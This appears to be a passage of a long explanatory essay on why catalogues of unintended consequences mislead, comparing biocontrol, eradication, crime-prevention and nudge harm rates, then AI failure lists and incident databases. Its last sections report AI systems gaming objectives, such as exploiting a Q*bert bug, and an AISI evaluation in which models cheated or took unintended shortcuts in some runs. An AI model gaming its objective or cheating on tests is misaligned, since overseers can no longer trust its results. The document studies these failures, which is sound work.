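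People who say that whoever sprayed houses in Borneo should have thought of the cats are probably overrating how obvious the danger was. Predictions written down beforehand, including those that turned out wrong, are a fairer test of foresight. If one of the repercussions predicted in the child-support memorandum that Hirschman criticised had come true, a later writer could have quoted that prediction as a warning that officials ignored, and left out the others.

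Sometimes written evidence shows that people foresaw the problem, as with the safeguards on the HFC-23 credits. The usual moral, that nobody thought about the incentives, doesn't fit these cases.

Hindsight probably makes catalogues more persuasive than they should be. When a harm looks inevitable in retrospect, readers tend to expect it from the next similar intervention, even if that one would turn out fine.

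### Side effects that nobody measures

A striking failure has several advantages in getting into a catalogue, but only if somebody notices it. There is a good deal of evidence that people who run and study interventions often don't look for harm outside the target.

*Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* (Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues, 2019) reports on a one-day workshop with 14 British policymakers, evaluators and researchers. Most of them thought unintended consequences were very common, and that people did not usually collect data on them systematically. Participants also suggested that evidence of such consequences has to meet a higher standard of proof than evidence that a policy works. They thought the reasons were political, since admitting to an unintended consequence amounts to admitting failure.

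The choice of measure can hide even a perverse result. The Scared Straight programme took young people on prison visits to frighten them away from crime. Participants classed it as counterproductive, but its supporters preferred an evaluation that measured awareness of prison immediately after the visit, and by that measure it worked.

Fourteen people's impressions can't establish how common side effects are. Oliver and colleagues had approached 44 officials, and those who spent a day discussing the subject may well have cared about it more than those who didn't. The participants also used the term broadly, including policies that had no effect and welcome surprises such as a quick fall in cardiac deaths after the smoking ban, so "very common" covers much more than harm.

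Karl-Erik Sveiby and colleagues searched the research on innovation and found that very little of it dealt with undesirable consequences. In *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025) examined a much smaller field, programmes that teach ordinary people to think critically about health claims. Of 35 reports of quantitative studies, only one assessed a possible adverse effect. The other 34 are not evidence that the programmes were harmless, because the researchers either didn't look for adverse effects or didn't report what they saw.

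Oxman and colleagues had also run into this problem. In a trial of their own programme for primary schools, they asked teachers to record and report any adverse outcomes, and no teacher reported one. When the researchers interviewed teachers, however, some said that the extra work and unfamiliar material had caused them stress. The stress may have been mild and well worth it, but the reporting system had missed it.

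Turner, Libert and colleagues (2024), in *The unintended consequences of school-based health and nutrition policies*, searched for American studies from 2013 to 2023 that had measured an unintended consequence, and found only 11. Their search returned 1,924 records, but keyword searches also pick up articles that aren't evaluations of school programmes, so 11 in 1,924 is not the share of evaluations that looked for side effects. Still, finding only 11 studies suggests that few researchers had examined the question in this well-funded field.

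The main concern was that programmes against obesity might push children into fasting, vomiting or taking diet pills. The studies mostly found no clinically important effect. In the strongest one, a randomised trial with 28,641 pupils in California, those whose schools measured their weight and height and reported the results to parents became slightly less satisfied with their weight, but were less likely to use such unhealthy methods of weight control. When nobody has measured an effect, the missing data are no more evidence of harm than of safety.

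In another study in the review, nine young people in hospital with eating disorders, 14% of those who answered a question about triggers, named health education. Their accounts are a good reason to investigate health classes, but they can't show how common the harm is because the study included only young people who were already ill.

Some side effects are easy to find once someone measures the right thing. When 11 elementary schools in Oregon replaced chocolate milk with skimmed milk, milk waste rose by 29%. If the researchers had recorded only sugar and calories, the change would have looked like a success.

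Retrospective reviews can also give little attention to harms, even for very large interventions. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) examines 25 articles that the medical journal BMJ published to assess how Britain, Canada and the United States had handled Covid-19. Of the 54,335 words in those articles, 346 (about 0.6%) were about harm from measures such as school closures. A separate commission by The Lancet, another medical journal, mentioned harms such as domestic violence and missed immunisations but did not address them in its recommendations.

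Counting words is a crude method. Some of the articles covered narrow subjects, such as disinformation or the sharing of evidence, so their authors had little reason to mention closed schools. Bavli and colleagues also argue that the reviews focused too much on the risk of governments doing too little, and they selected the reviews to make that case. Their count does show that a compiler who relied on these prominent reviews would have found almost no side effects to list. It doesn't show that the harms were large, or that they went unstudied, since Bavli and colleagues themselves cite research on learning loss.

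In 2008, Daniel Doak and colleagues asked experienced field ecologists whether they had come across big, unexpected changes in a species' numbers, and most had seen at least one. Such a surprise may not fit the paper a researcher had planned to write, so it can easily remain an anecdote among colleagues.

### Overcounted and missing harms

Catalogues favour dramatic cases and miss quiet ones, but these two biases don't cancel out because they affect different harms. People retell stories of cheating bounty hunters and parachuted cats, and mostly ignore the bounties and spraying campaigns that went without incident. A reader who judges by the number of such stories will therefore overestimate how often such harm occurs. Slow or diffuse harms, such as the teachers' stress and the wasted milk, lack that drama, and if nobody measures them they may be missing altogether, however often they happen.

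It is harder to say how much to adjust for this. One could use Eisensee and Strömberg's figures to make a correction like Wald's between earthquakes and droughts, but such a correction scales up recorded cases, so it cannot account for a kind of harm that has no entries. It is therefore an open question whether the total harm from interventions is larger or smaller than catalogues suggest, and reviews of side effects can settle it only for the side effects that somebody decided to measure.

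One remedy is to decide what to look for before the intervention starts. Oxman and colleagues listed possible harms of their teaching programme and revised the list after comments from 38 experts. The final categories are bad decisions, psychological harm, unfairness, harm to groups, waste, and anything else. Interviews with three teachers, one each from Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, found nothing missing. That is a very small check, and a list like this can contain only harms that somebody thought of. But with a list, evaluators know to measure each harm whether or not it would make a good story.

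## Reviews that count the harmless interventions too

In a few fields, people have listed every intervention they tried, whether or not it went wrong. These lists provide the total number of attempts, which a catalogue of unintended consequences lacks. The best ones come from biological control, in which people release one species to control another, usually an insect from the pest's native region. Biological control has also produced some famous disasters, so we can compare the impression those disasters give with an actual count.

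Biological control became popular because of its success against the cottony cushion scale, an insect that was devastating California's young citrus industry in the 1880s. According to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025), even fumigating the trees with hydrogen cyanide had not stopped it. Albert Koebele, a US government entomologist, found a beetle in Australia that ate the scale. Scientists released the beetle near Los Angeles in April 1889, and the infestation was over by the end of the year.

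The disasters came from predators with broader diets. Sugar planters brought mongooses to Jamaica in 1872 and to Hawaii in 1883 to kill rats in the cane fields, and the mongooses also ate native birds, eggs and reptiles. In 1935 Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging its crop. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. In the 1950s people released the rosy wolfsnail, which hunts other snails, in Hawaii, where it drove some native snails to extinction. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, call the effects of the toad and the wolfsnail on wildlife catastrophic.

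It would be unfair to judge insects released against weeds by what toads did. They belong in different reference classes because a toad eats whatever fits in its mouth, while a typical weed insect feeds on a few related plants. That difference could be known before the release, which matters because a field that drew such lines only after seeing harm could leave every failure out of its record. People who release weed insects also follow a voluntary code from 1999, which tells them to use only safe and approved agents, according to iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*.

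### Insects released against weeds

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, listed 512 agents, most of them insects, that people had released against weeds by May 2012. They then searched the literature for reports that an agent had damaged plants other than its target. They graded the damage on a five-step scale, which they adapted from one that New Zealand's regulators used. Simplified a little, it looks like this:

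| Grade | What happens to the plant |
|---|---|
| Minimal | The agent feeds on it occasionally but hardly ever develops on it |
| Minor | The agent damages fewer than half the plants in a season, and they recover |
| Moderate | The agent maintains itself on the plant and reduces reproduction across the population |
| Major | Plants die, and the effect on the population is readily detectable |
| Massive | Plants die before reproducing, and the population falls rapidly or the species disappears |

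Suckling and Sforza call harm significant if it is moderate or worse, because milder damage doesn't hurt the plant's population. They found no report of damage to other plants from 469 of the 512 agents. Another 33 had done minimal damage and six minor damage. The remaining four, or 0.8%, were known to have done significant harm.

The results are a little worse if one counts cases instead of agents. The 43 agents that did any damage account for 140 cases with enough information to grade. (The abstract gives this as 140 plants, but the main text lists 116 kinds of plant, some more than once because different insects attacked them or because the harm differed between places.) About 8% of the cases were worse than minor, all of them caused by the same four insects attacking cacti or thistles.

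The cactus moth got the worst grade, for the harm it is doing to a rare cactus in Florida. It had become famous for suppressing prickly pear in Australia, and in 1957 people released it on Caribbean islands against native prickly pears, which they regarded as weeds. From there it reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants. Suckling and Sforza point out that nobody deliberately introduced two of the four insects, including the cactus moth, to the places they harmed most. For the moth, this is a weak defence, since people had released it not far from Florida.

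The other three insects are weevils that attack thistles. The best known, the thistle seed weevil, was released in North America in 1969. Its testers had tried it on only one native thistle of the relevant group, and had checked only whether adult weevils would eat it. Farmers wanted weedy thistles gone, and the authorities cared far more about crops than about wild plants. Native thistles were an omitted variable. The testers had evidence that the weevil might attack them, but the rules didn't require anyone to protect them.

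### Whether anyone would have noticed

The figure of 0.8% counts only known harm. Suckling and Sforza admit that most programmes lack follow-up studies, but they doubt that many cases of moderate or worse harm have gone completely unobserved. This is partly true by definition, because their scale rates damage to a plant population as major if the effect is "readily detectable". A slow decline that is hard to detect would arguably not qualify.

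More thorough searches give better evidence. For *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) started from a world register that lists releases whether or not they did harm, then added theses, unpublished reports and information from individual researchers. They found that 60 of 457 agents released by 2008, or 13.1%, had attacked other plants, compared with 8.4% in the earlier review. Winston, Day and colleagues (2020) have since put the register online as *Biological Control of Weeds*.

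The number of seriously harmful agents did not go up. Hinz and colleagues put it at two, both weevils on Suckling and Sforza's list, and discuss the cactus moth separately. The extra searching found more minor feeding damage but no new serious cases, as one would expect if people already knew about the big ones.

Researchers in New Zealand have surveyed systematically for damage, which allows a similar comparison. Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman (2017), in *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective*, report that 8 of the 33 agents surveyed, or 24%, attack plants other than their targets. That is three times the worldwide rate, probably, they think, because New Zealanders looked harder. None of the eight had done more than minor damage. This supports the claim about major harm, but only weakly, since finding no major damage among 33 agents rules out only rates above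 about 9%.

There is also evidence that harm can be missed. A 1987 paper described the thistle seed weevil feeding on native thistles in California, but the paper that set off a wide debate about the damage appeared in 1997, 28 years after the release. Hinz and colleagues write that records of such attacks too often come from chance observations. They also found that few researchers had measured how agents spilling over from a nearby weed affect a whole plant population. In a review of South African work, Paterson, Motitsoe and Hill say that evaluations after release are generally lacking worldwide. George Heimpel, a biological control researcher, told Undark that this is because it is easier to get money to fight a pest than to study one that is already under control.

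The claim is probably right about conspicuous plants in countries with many botanists, and Hinz and colleagues defend it mainly for the countries most active in weed control. The claim is less convincing for obscure herbs in remote places, since hardly anyone would have counted them before the insect arrived.

### Leaving out the agents nobody watched

The New Zealand figures show how much the denominator matters. Of the 50 agents released there by 2008, eight attacked plants other than their targets, which is 16%. Dividing by the 33 agents that researchers had surveyed gives 24%. Hinz and colleagues say the number of surveyed agents isn't known for other regions, so the worldwide rate can't be corrected in the same way, but we can estimate how much a correction might change it.

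Suppose people have watched m of the 512 agents closely enough to notice any significant harm. The four agents known to have caused such harm must be among them, so the rate in this group is 4/m.

| Agents watched closely enough | Rate of significant harm |
|---|---|
| 512, all of them | 0.8% |
| 338, the same share as in New Zealand | 1.2% |
| 128, a quarter | 3.1% |
| 51, a tenth | 7.8% |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the danger. If biologists study an agent because somebody has already seen it on the wrong plant, the watched agents are more harmful than the unwatched ones. The rate of significant harm for all 512 agents would be 0.8% if the unwatched agents did none, and 4/m, where m is the number of watched agents, if they were as harmful as the watched ones. The true rate is probably between the two.

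Some agents died out, so they could hardly have done lasting harm. About 36% of the agents released against weeds in New Zealand never established themselves. If the share were the same worldwide, about 328 agents would have survived, and four of those is 1.2%. Applying both corrections in full would overcorrect, because they overlap: nobody surveys an insect that died out.

The right rate depends on what it is used for. An official deciding whether to approve a release needs the rate per agent released, since the new insect may die out too. Someone who wants to know how dangerous an established insect is should count only the agents that survived.

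### Insects released against insects

People have released many more agents against insect pests than against weeds. Hajek and colleagues put the number of insect agents at more than 2,000, and report that a 2009 worldwide review found measured harm to native wildlife from only eight. That is at most 0.4%, half the rate of significant harm from weed agents.

Of 313 parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it) that people introduced into North America, 16% sometimes attacked species other than their targets. In Hawaii, a 1988 survey found reports of such attacks for 22% of 243 agents. Both rates are higher than the 8% to 13% for weed agents worldwide. Insects released against insects therefore look worse than weed agents when a chance observation is enough to record an attack, but better when someone has to count a native population over time, most likely because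 few people did the counting. Hajek and colleagues say that proper evaluation of such effects "has seldom been done" and that closer examination would reveal more of them.

Officials had also worried less beforehand about insects released to control other insects. An insect that eats plants might eat crops, so biologists began early to test what else weed-control agents would eat. In Australia, biologists did not begin similar tests on insects released against other insects until the 1980s.

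A single entry may represent harm to many species. One of the eight agents is a parasitic fly that people released in the United States early in the twentieth century to control the gypsy moth. Biologists have since found it attacking at least 200 native species of moth and butterfly, and have measured declines in some.

Another of the eight may not belong there. In the usual story, a fly released in Fiji to save the coconut palms wiped out both the coconut moth and a harmless native relative. Hajek and colleagues cite a 2006 reassessment by Mark Hoddle, who thought nobody could conclude this without a comprehensive survey. A review that counts harmless interventions too can still include doubtful cases, although here one case hardly changes the rate.

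As with the weeds, many agents never became established. The US government's Invasive Species Advisory Committee (ISAC 2016) cites an establishment rate of 35% for predators and parasitoids imported to control invasive insects. At that rate, about 700 of 2,000 agents would have become established, and the eight would be about 1.1% of those.

### Falling rates and the cost of caution

Agents released to control weeds seem to have become safer. Hinz and colleagues found that 18.2% of the agents first released before about 1960 had attacked plants other than their targets, compared with 9.9% of those first released from 1991 to 2008. That decline could be chance (p = 0.06), but the share of releases that led to such attacks fell from 14.8% to 5.3%, which is very unlikely to be chance. The share of agents that could live permanently on a non-target plant fell from 12% to 1%.

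Some of the apparent improvement may come from shorter follow-up, since there has been less time to notice harm from recent agents. Hinz and colleagues left out releases after 2008 partly for this reason. Hinz later gave Undark a figure of about 5% for agents released between 2009 and 2016. That figure comes from a paper published in 2020, when those agents had been out for 4 to 11 years. Most people still considered the thistle seed weevil a success 11 years after its release.

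But there is good reason to think much of the improvement is real. Hinz and colleagues sorted the attacks into 132 cases and found that people could have predicted 70 of them from what was known before the release. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the agent later attacked. In the remaining four, testers had tried the plant and judged it safe, and none of these attacks did significant harm. Testers could therefore expect fewer surprises as they added more native relatives of the weed to their test lists.

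One of those four failures involved a moth that New Zealand released in 1992 to eat the seed pods of gorse. The testers worked with moths from England, which were highly selective. But the release included moths from Portugal, which later tests showed would eat a wider range of plants. The moths also emerged when little gorse was in flower, so tests that let them choose between gorse and other plants were misleading. The moths went on to attack other plants, but these were exotic weeds, so the attacks caused little concern.

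Testing works less well for harm that passes through several species. Devos, Craig and colleagues (2019) write in *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* that assessing which plants an insect will eat can be straightforward, but that the ability to predict effects on food webs "all but vanishes". Suckling and Sforza found only four cases of significant indirect harm, and regarded two of them as hypothetical. In one of these two, beetles were killing tamarisk, an invasive shrub in which an endangered American bird nests. The US government stopped people from moving the beetles between states. The figure of over 99% covers only direct damage to plants, so it excludes harm to such birds.

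Lists of harmful biological control agents cannot show the harm caused by caution. Testing and permits for one agent in the United States can take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark, and the number of new agents has dropped sharply worldwide. Hinz and other researchers identified several successful agents that would probably not get approval today. In Hawaii, a wasp that arrived in 2005 was killing the native wiliwili tree so fast that people began storing its seeds in case it died out. In 2008 officials released a second wasp that eats the larvae of the first, and the tree survived. If officials had refused and the tree had died out, its loss would not have been counted as harm from biological control.

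### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Conservationists also remove animals from islands, usually rats, cats or goats that people brought there and that the native species can't cope with. Holly Jones and colleagues reviewed the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2016, using publications, databases and interviews with experts. They found that 596 populations of native animals had benefited from 251 eradications and eight, or 1.3% of the total, had suffered.

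This denominator is incomplete because it includes only populations for which somebody reported a change. Jones and colleagues say that monitoring was sporadic, and think the true benefits are larger than those they found. The same argument applies to the harm. The 251 eradications are also only those with a known benefit, so the sample is also biased towards success.

The case people usually cite against eradications is Macquarie, an Australian island between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sealers left cats and rabbits there in the nineteenth century. In 1978 rangers began infecting the rabbits with the myxoma virus, and the rabbit population fell from about 130,000 to fewer than 20,000. The rangers then set out to remove the cats, which were killing seabirds, and eliminated the last one in 2000. Within a few years there were more than 100,000 rabbits again, and they had stripped the vegetation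 from many of the island's slopes. In 2009 Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the rabbits' return on the removal of the cats, which had been eating rabbits.

John Dowding and colleagues disputed this in the same journal later that year. They thought Bergstrom's group had overestimated the cats' effect, and that the virus had become less effective at about the same time. The rabbits had reached 130,000 in the 1970s even with plenty of cats around. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that the cats had still mattered.

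The earlier abundance of rabbits shows that cats alone could not control them. But the cats may have helped limit the rabbits once the virus had reduced their numbers, because the same number of cats would then kill a much larger share of them. The two causes can't be separated by timing, since the cats and the virus's effect declined together.

On either account this was a side effect, because the rangers did get rid of the cats. It was also temporary. Helicopters dropped poisoned bait in 2010 and 2011, and in 2014 officials declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice. The bait also killed many gulls, skuas and giant petrels. Accounts that stop in 2009 omit the eradication, and a review would have graded the case differently with ten years of follow-up than with fifteen.

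### Crime prevention and behaviour change

Criminologists have something like a register in the systematic reviews of the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network. Its reviewers try to find every sound evaluation of a kind of programme, published or not. In 2014 Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque checked 15 of these reviews for harmful programmes. About 3% of the several hundred results were harmful.

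That rate is close to what chance would produce. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time, and half of those chance results would be in the direction of harm. So if none of the programmes had any effect, about 2.5% of the evaluations would still find significant harm. But small evaluations often miss real harm. The true share of harmful programmes could therefore be well below or well above 3%.

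Repeated trials can establish whether a single programme backfires. The clearest example is Scared Straight, which took young people on prison visits. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues pooled the randomised trials and found that young people who made the visits went on to commit more offences than those who didn't. This perverse result is much better documented than the cobra story.

Some harm appears only after decades, and hardly any crime-prevention study lasts that long. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, counsellors befriended several hundred boys for about five years. The first evaluation found little difference between them and a matched group. When Joan McCord traced the men thirty years later, the counselled men had done worse on several measures, including health and repeat offending.

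Some programmes try to change behaviour, for example with reminders or by comparing people with their neighbours. Magda Osman and colleagues (2020) collected several dozen studies of such programmes that had failed or backfired, and sorted them by what went wrong. Because they chose only failures, their catalogue can't show how often such programmes cause harm.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained a fuller record from two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to government letters, forms and messages. It covered 126 trials involving 23 million people. On average, the changes raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials of similar changes in academic journals was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to the selective publication of successes. Most nudges do a little good, but a reader of the journals alone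 would greatly overestimate their effect, and Osman's collection alone would give the impression that they backfire.

### Two celebrated backfires, tested again

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published a perverse result. They gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, some with a correction added. One article suggested that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them. Many articles about the futility of arguing with people cited this "backfire effect".

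Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments, published in 2019, they showed more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects where a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts.

The original students may still have answered as Nyhan and Reifler reported, but the samples were small and the research covered several issues and subgroups, so one strong result could have been partly luck. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on a further study, in which corrections again made people's beliefs more accurate. Nyhan has since written that the backfire effect can't explain why political misperceptions last. A correction may still fail to change how anyone votes, but that is futility in Hirschman's sense rather than perversity.

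The other result concerns risk compensation, the idea that people who feel protected take more risks and so lose some or all of the protection. In 2016 Tim Gamble and Ian Walker had 80 adults play a computer game in which they earned more by inflating a balloon further, but lost the money if it burst. Half wore a bicycle helmet and half a baseball cap, supposedly to hold a piece of equipment. Those in helmets took more risks. Journalists linked this to the claim that helmets make cyclists reckless.

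People may behave differently in a computer game than on a road. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed about two dozen studies of helmets and risky behaviour and found little or no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. Many of these studies only compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and cautious people may be more likely to wear one, which would hide some compensation. The review can't exclude a small effect, but there is no good evidence of one large enough to cancel the protection helmets give. Hirschman had guessed that riskier driving wouldn't cancel the protection of seatbelts either.

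Surprising findings from small studies spread for much the same reason as stories about cobras, and bigger follow-up studies often get less surprising results. But Scared Straight's perverse result held up when researchers pooled the trials.

### The rates side by side

| Field | Denominator | Harm rate | What counts as harm | Length of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents against weeds, from Suckling and Sforza | 512 agents released by 2012 | 0.8% | Damage to a plant population | Months to about 150 years, mostly unplanned |
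| Agents against weeds, from Hinz and colleagues | 457 agents released by 2008 | 13.1% | Any recorded attack on another plant | At least ten years, mostly unplanned |
| Agents against weeds in New Zealand, from Paynter and colleagues | 33 surveyed agents | 24% | Any recorded attack on another plant | Varies, with planned surveys |
| Insects against insects, from Hajek and colleagues | More than 2,000 agents | At most 0.4% | Measured decline in native species | Up to a century or more, rarely planned |
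| Mammal eradications on islands, from Jones and colleagues | 604 native populations with a known response | 1.3% | Population suffers | Varies, with sporadic monitoring |
| Crime prevention, from Welsh and Rocque | Several hundred results | About 3% | Significantly worse outcome | Varies, seldom decades |
| Behaviour change, from Osman and colleagues | None, failures only | Unknown | Failure or backfire | Varies |
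| Corrections of false beliefs, from Wood and Porter | 52 issues | 0% | Belief moves away from the facts | Minutes |
| Bicycle helmets, from Esmaeilikia and colleagues | About two dozen studies, not interventions | No rate | Riskier behaviour | Varies |

An average of these rates would be meaningless, since it would mostly reflect which fields happened to have a reviewer. The rates count different things, such as agents, animal populations, results of evaluations and political issues. The top three rows cover many of the same insects but range from 0.8% to 24%, because a nibbled leaf counts in two of them but not in the other. The rates also cover different lengths of time, from a zero measured within minutes to a rate that accumulated over a century. And each field finds a different, usually unknown, share of the harm it causes.

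Not all of these were optimized interventions, either. Island eradications fit the definition best, since their explicit target is to leave no animals and people check whether they have reached it. The nudge units' trials also fit, as do crime programmes judged by a measured rate of offending. Corrections and helmets fit poorly, since in most of the studies nobody was adjusting anything to reach a target.

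Biological control has an explicit target, the weed or the pest, but people often measure its effect on that target poorly. According to Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, Kayri Havens and colleagues reviewed more than 425 papers and found that under 3% both had an adequate design and showed a measurable effect on the weed. Estimates of success vary accordingly. EPPO, a plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises an analysis in which 65.7% of the targeted weeds came under some degree of control, while ISAC cites a study that called only 27% of programmes against invasive plants successful. Nobody can adjust an insect after its release to improve its score, the way a manager can adjust a bounty, and the insect doesn't respond to the score as a bounty hunter does.

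That difference matters because the most famous backfires involve people responding to a payment. None of these reviews covers bounties, and it would be hard to list every bounty that governments have paid, so the share that backfired is unknown.

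## Lists of AI failures and measured failure rates

Unlike the Hanoi rat bounty, a test of an AI system can be rerun many times. Testers can log every attempt and count the failures, so a failure rate is sometimes available. But the best-known records of AI failures are still lists, and they have the same problems as other catalogues.

### Two lists from 2018

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, published a list of cases of specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People who cut the tails off live rats and let the rats go did much the same. In one case on the list, a program playing the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points.

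Krakovna merged several existing lists, including one by Branwen, who had searched for the source of the tank story. Anyone could then send in more cases through an online form. She kept those in which the system had clearly exploited its objective and left out merely odd solutions. Researchers supplied most of the cases, so the press had little influence on them. The list began with 30 cases and later grew to 50.

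Krakovna found her list of AI failures useful for persuading people that safety problems are hard. Someone who hears about one loophole tends to reply that you can just close it, but that reply is less convincing after fifty examples. Using a catalogue this way is fair, because fifty genuine cases show that loopholes come in more varieties than a designer is likely to think of. Krakovna also thought people shared the list partly because it was fun to read, so contributors were probably more likely to send in funny failures than dull ones.

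In 2018, Lehman and colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' stories about digital evolution, in which a program makes many copies of a simulated organism or design with small random changes and keeps the ones that score best. They described the collection as "fact-checked" and believed it was the first of its kind. Such stories rarely appeared in scientific papers, because researchers fixed the bug, changed the experiment and reduced the surprise to a single data point.

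These two lists have better sources than most catalogues of policy failures, since many of the contributors had built or run the systems themselves. They are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe programs that played games or evolved in simulations, from before the large language models that most people now mean by AI. (A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, which it can then continue, answer questions about or act on.)

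### Databases that depend on the press

The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it partly on the public register of software security flaws. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 third-party reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident.

The editors' guide of the AI Incident Database defines an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors do not check every factual claim themselves, so an accusation in a newspaper can be enough. That is reasonable for people who want early warning of new problems, but it means that some entries may be as doubtful as the cobra story.

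The rules also change over time. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions, but computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what counts as AI, so its editors apply a growing set of rules. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) write in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that one reason for adding rules was that, two years after the launch, the review queue had filled up with reports of risks that had not yet harmed anyone. They created a separate category for these, called issues, and another for variants, which are incidents much like one already on file. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on when editors treat similar harms as one incident.

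The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which relies on software, held about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, about 26 times as many as the AI Incident Database had in September 2024. Much of the difference must come from how the two lists collect cases.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, in which AI led to harm, hazards, in which it could plausibly do so, and unrelated events. They also classify the individual articles, and the most common label is used. Another model writes the title and summary. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. It doesn't yet accept submissions from the public, though it is developing a way to do so.

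The same page reports that the monitor finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day among about 1,000 AI events, and elsewhere that it finds 30 a day. This means that between 1% and 3% of AI news events qualify as incidents or hazards. These percentages are shares of news events, so they don't measure how often people who use AI come to harm.

Of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, the software classed 11 as incidents and six as hazards. The hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. In at least seven of the incidents, people used AI tools to do something wrong, such as faking photographs of actors or breaking into government networks. One was about a police officer who allegedly used a number-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car. Hardly any of the 17 entries describe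 an AI system that met its target and harmed something its designers had left out of that target.

One of the 11 incidents was largely a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had let two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no real users and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The monitor's automatic explanation mentions the disabled safeguards but concludes that the event "demonstrates realized harm". The drone story was distorted more, because its test never took place. The same entry also covers real cyberattacks on the Canadian government, which seem to have their own entry under the same date.

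| List | Who supplies the cases | What qualifies | Dependence on the press | Latest known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's list | Other lists, then anyone | A system exploits its stated objective | Little | 50 cases, from 30 in April 2018 |
| *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* | Researchers in the field | Evolved programs surprise their makers | Little | One collection, 2018 |
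| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Heavy | Over 750 incidents, September 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Software that sorts news | Actual or plausible harm involving AI | Total | About 19,533 entries, December 2026 |

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, according to Time, and by October 2025 that year's total had passed the total for 2024. This increase alone does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

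The number of harmful entries is again roughly Npa, where N is now the number of uses. If the count rose by 50% in each of two years, it grew 2.25 times, but we can't tell from this alone how the share of harmful uses changed. The share could have more than doubled. But if people used AI three times as much at the end as at the start, and newspapers were equally likely to report each case, the share fell by a quarter.

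Press attention affects the recording probability, a, and *Time* itself attributes part of the rise to it. The OECD tries to correct for this by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the amount of AI news, and by that measure they have become less common. The share of news is a better guide than the raw count if newspapers have more reporters covering AI, but it can still mislead because AI is in the news for many reasons besides harm. Suppose AI news triples, largely because of investment and new products, while reported incidents double and actual use grows by half. Incidents then fall by a third as a share of the news but rise by a third per use.

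OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some fall and some fluctuate. A theme's share can fall even while its harms increase, if another theme grows faster. Coverage may also depend on where a case happens. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks across countries and political outlooks. A ranking of countries by the number of AI incidents would partly reflect differences in what their newspapers report.

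Both studies are about attention, so they don't estimate how much of the rise in incidents is real. Eisensee and Strömberg could compare the news with a separate database of disasters, but the database of AI incidents is itself compiled from news reports.

Changes in how incidents are classified or reported also affect the count. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its earlier classification software with language models, and it has been reclassifying older entries to match. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommend mandatory formats for reporting incidents and an independent agency to investigate them. A government that adopted these measures would probably see its count jump in the first year even if AI did no more harm than before. The new figures would still be more useful than news reports, especially for harms that the press doesn't cover.

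### Evaluations that log every run

In an evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and record what it does each time, so they can report harmless runs as well as failures. The models usually work as agents, which take many steps by themselves and use tools such as a web browser or a command line.

In July 2026, AISI reported on what it calls cheating. In its tests, a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated computer system. Some models broke the rules or took a shortcut that the testers had not intended. According to The Decoder, all five models did so in some runs:

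| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
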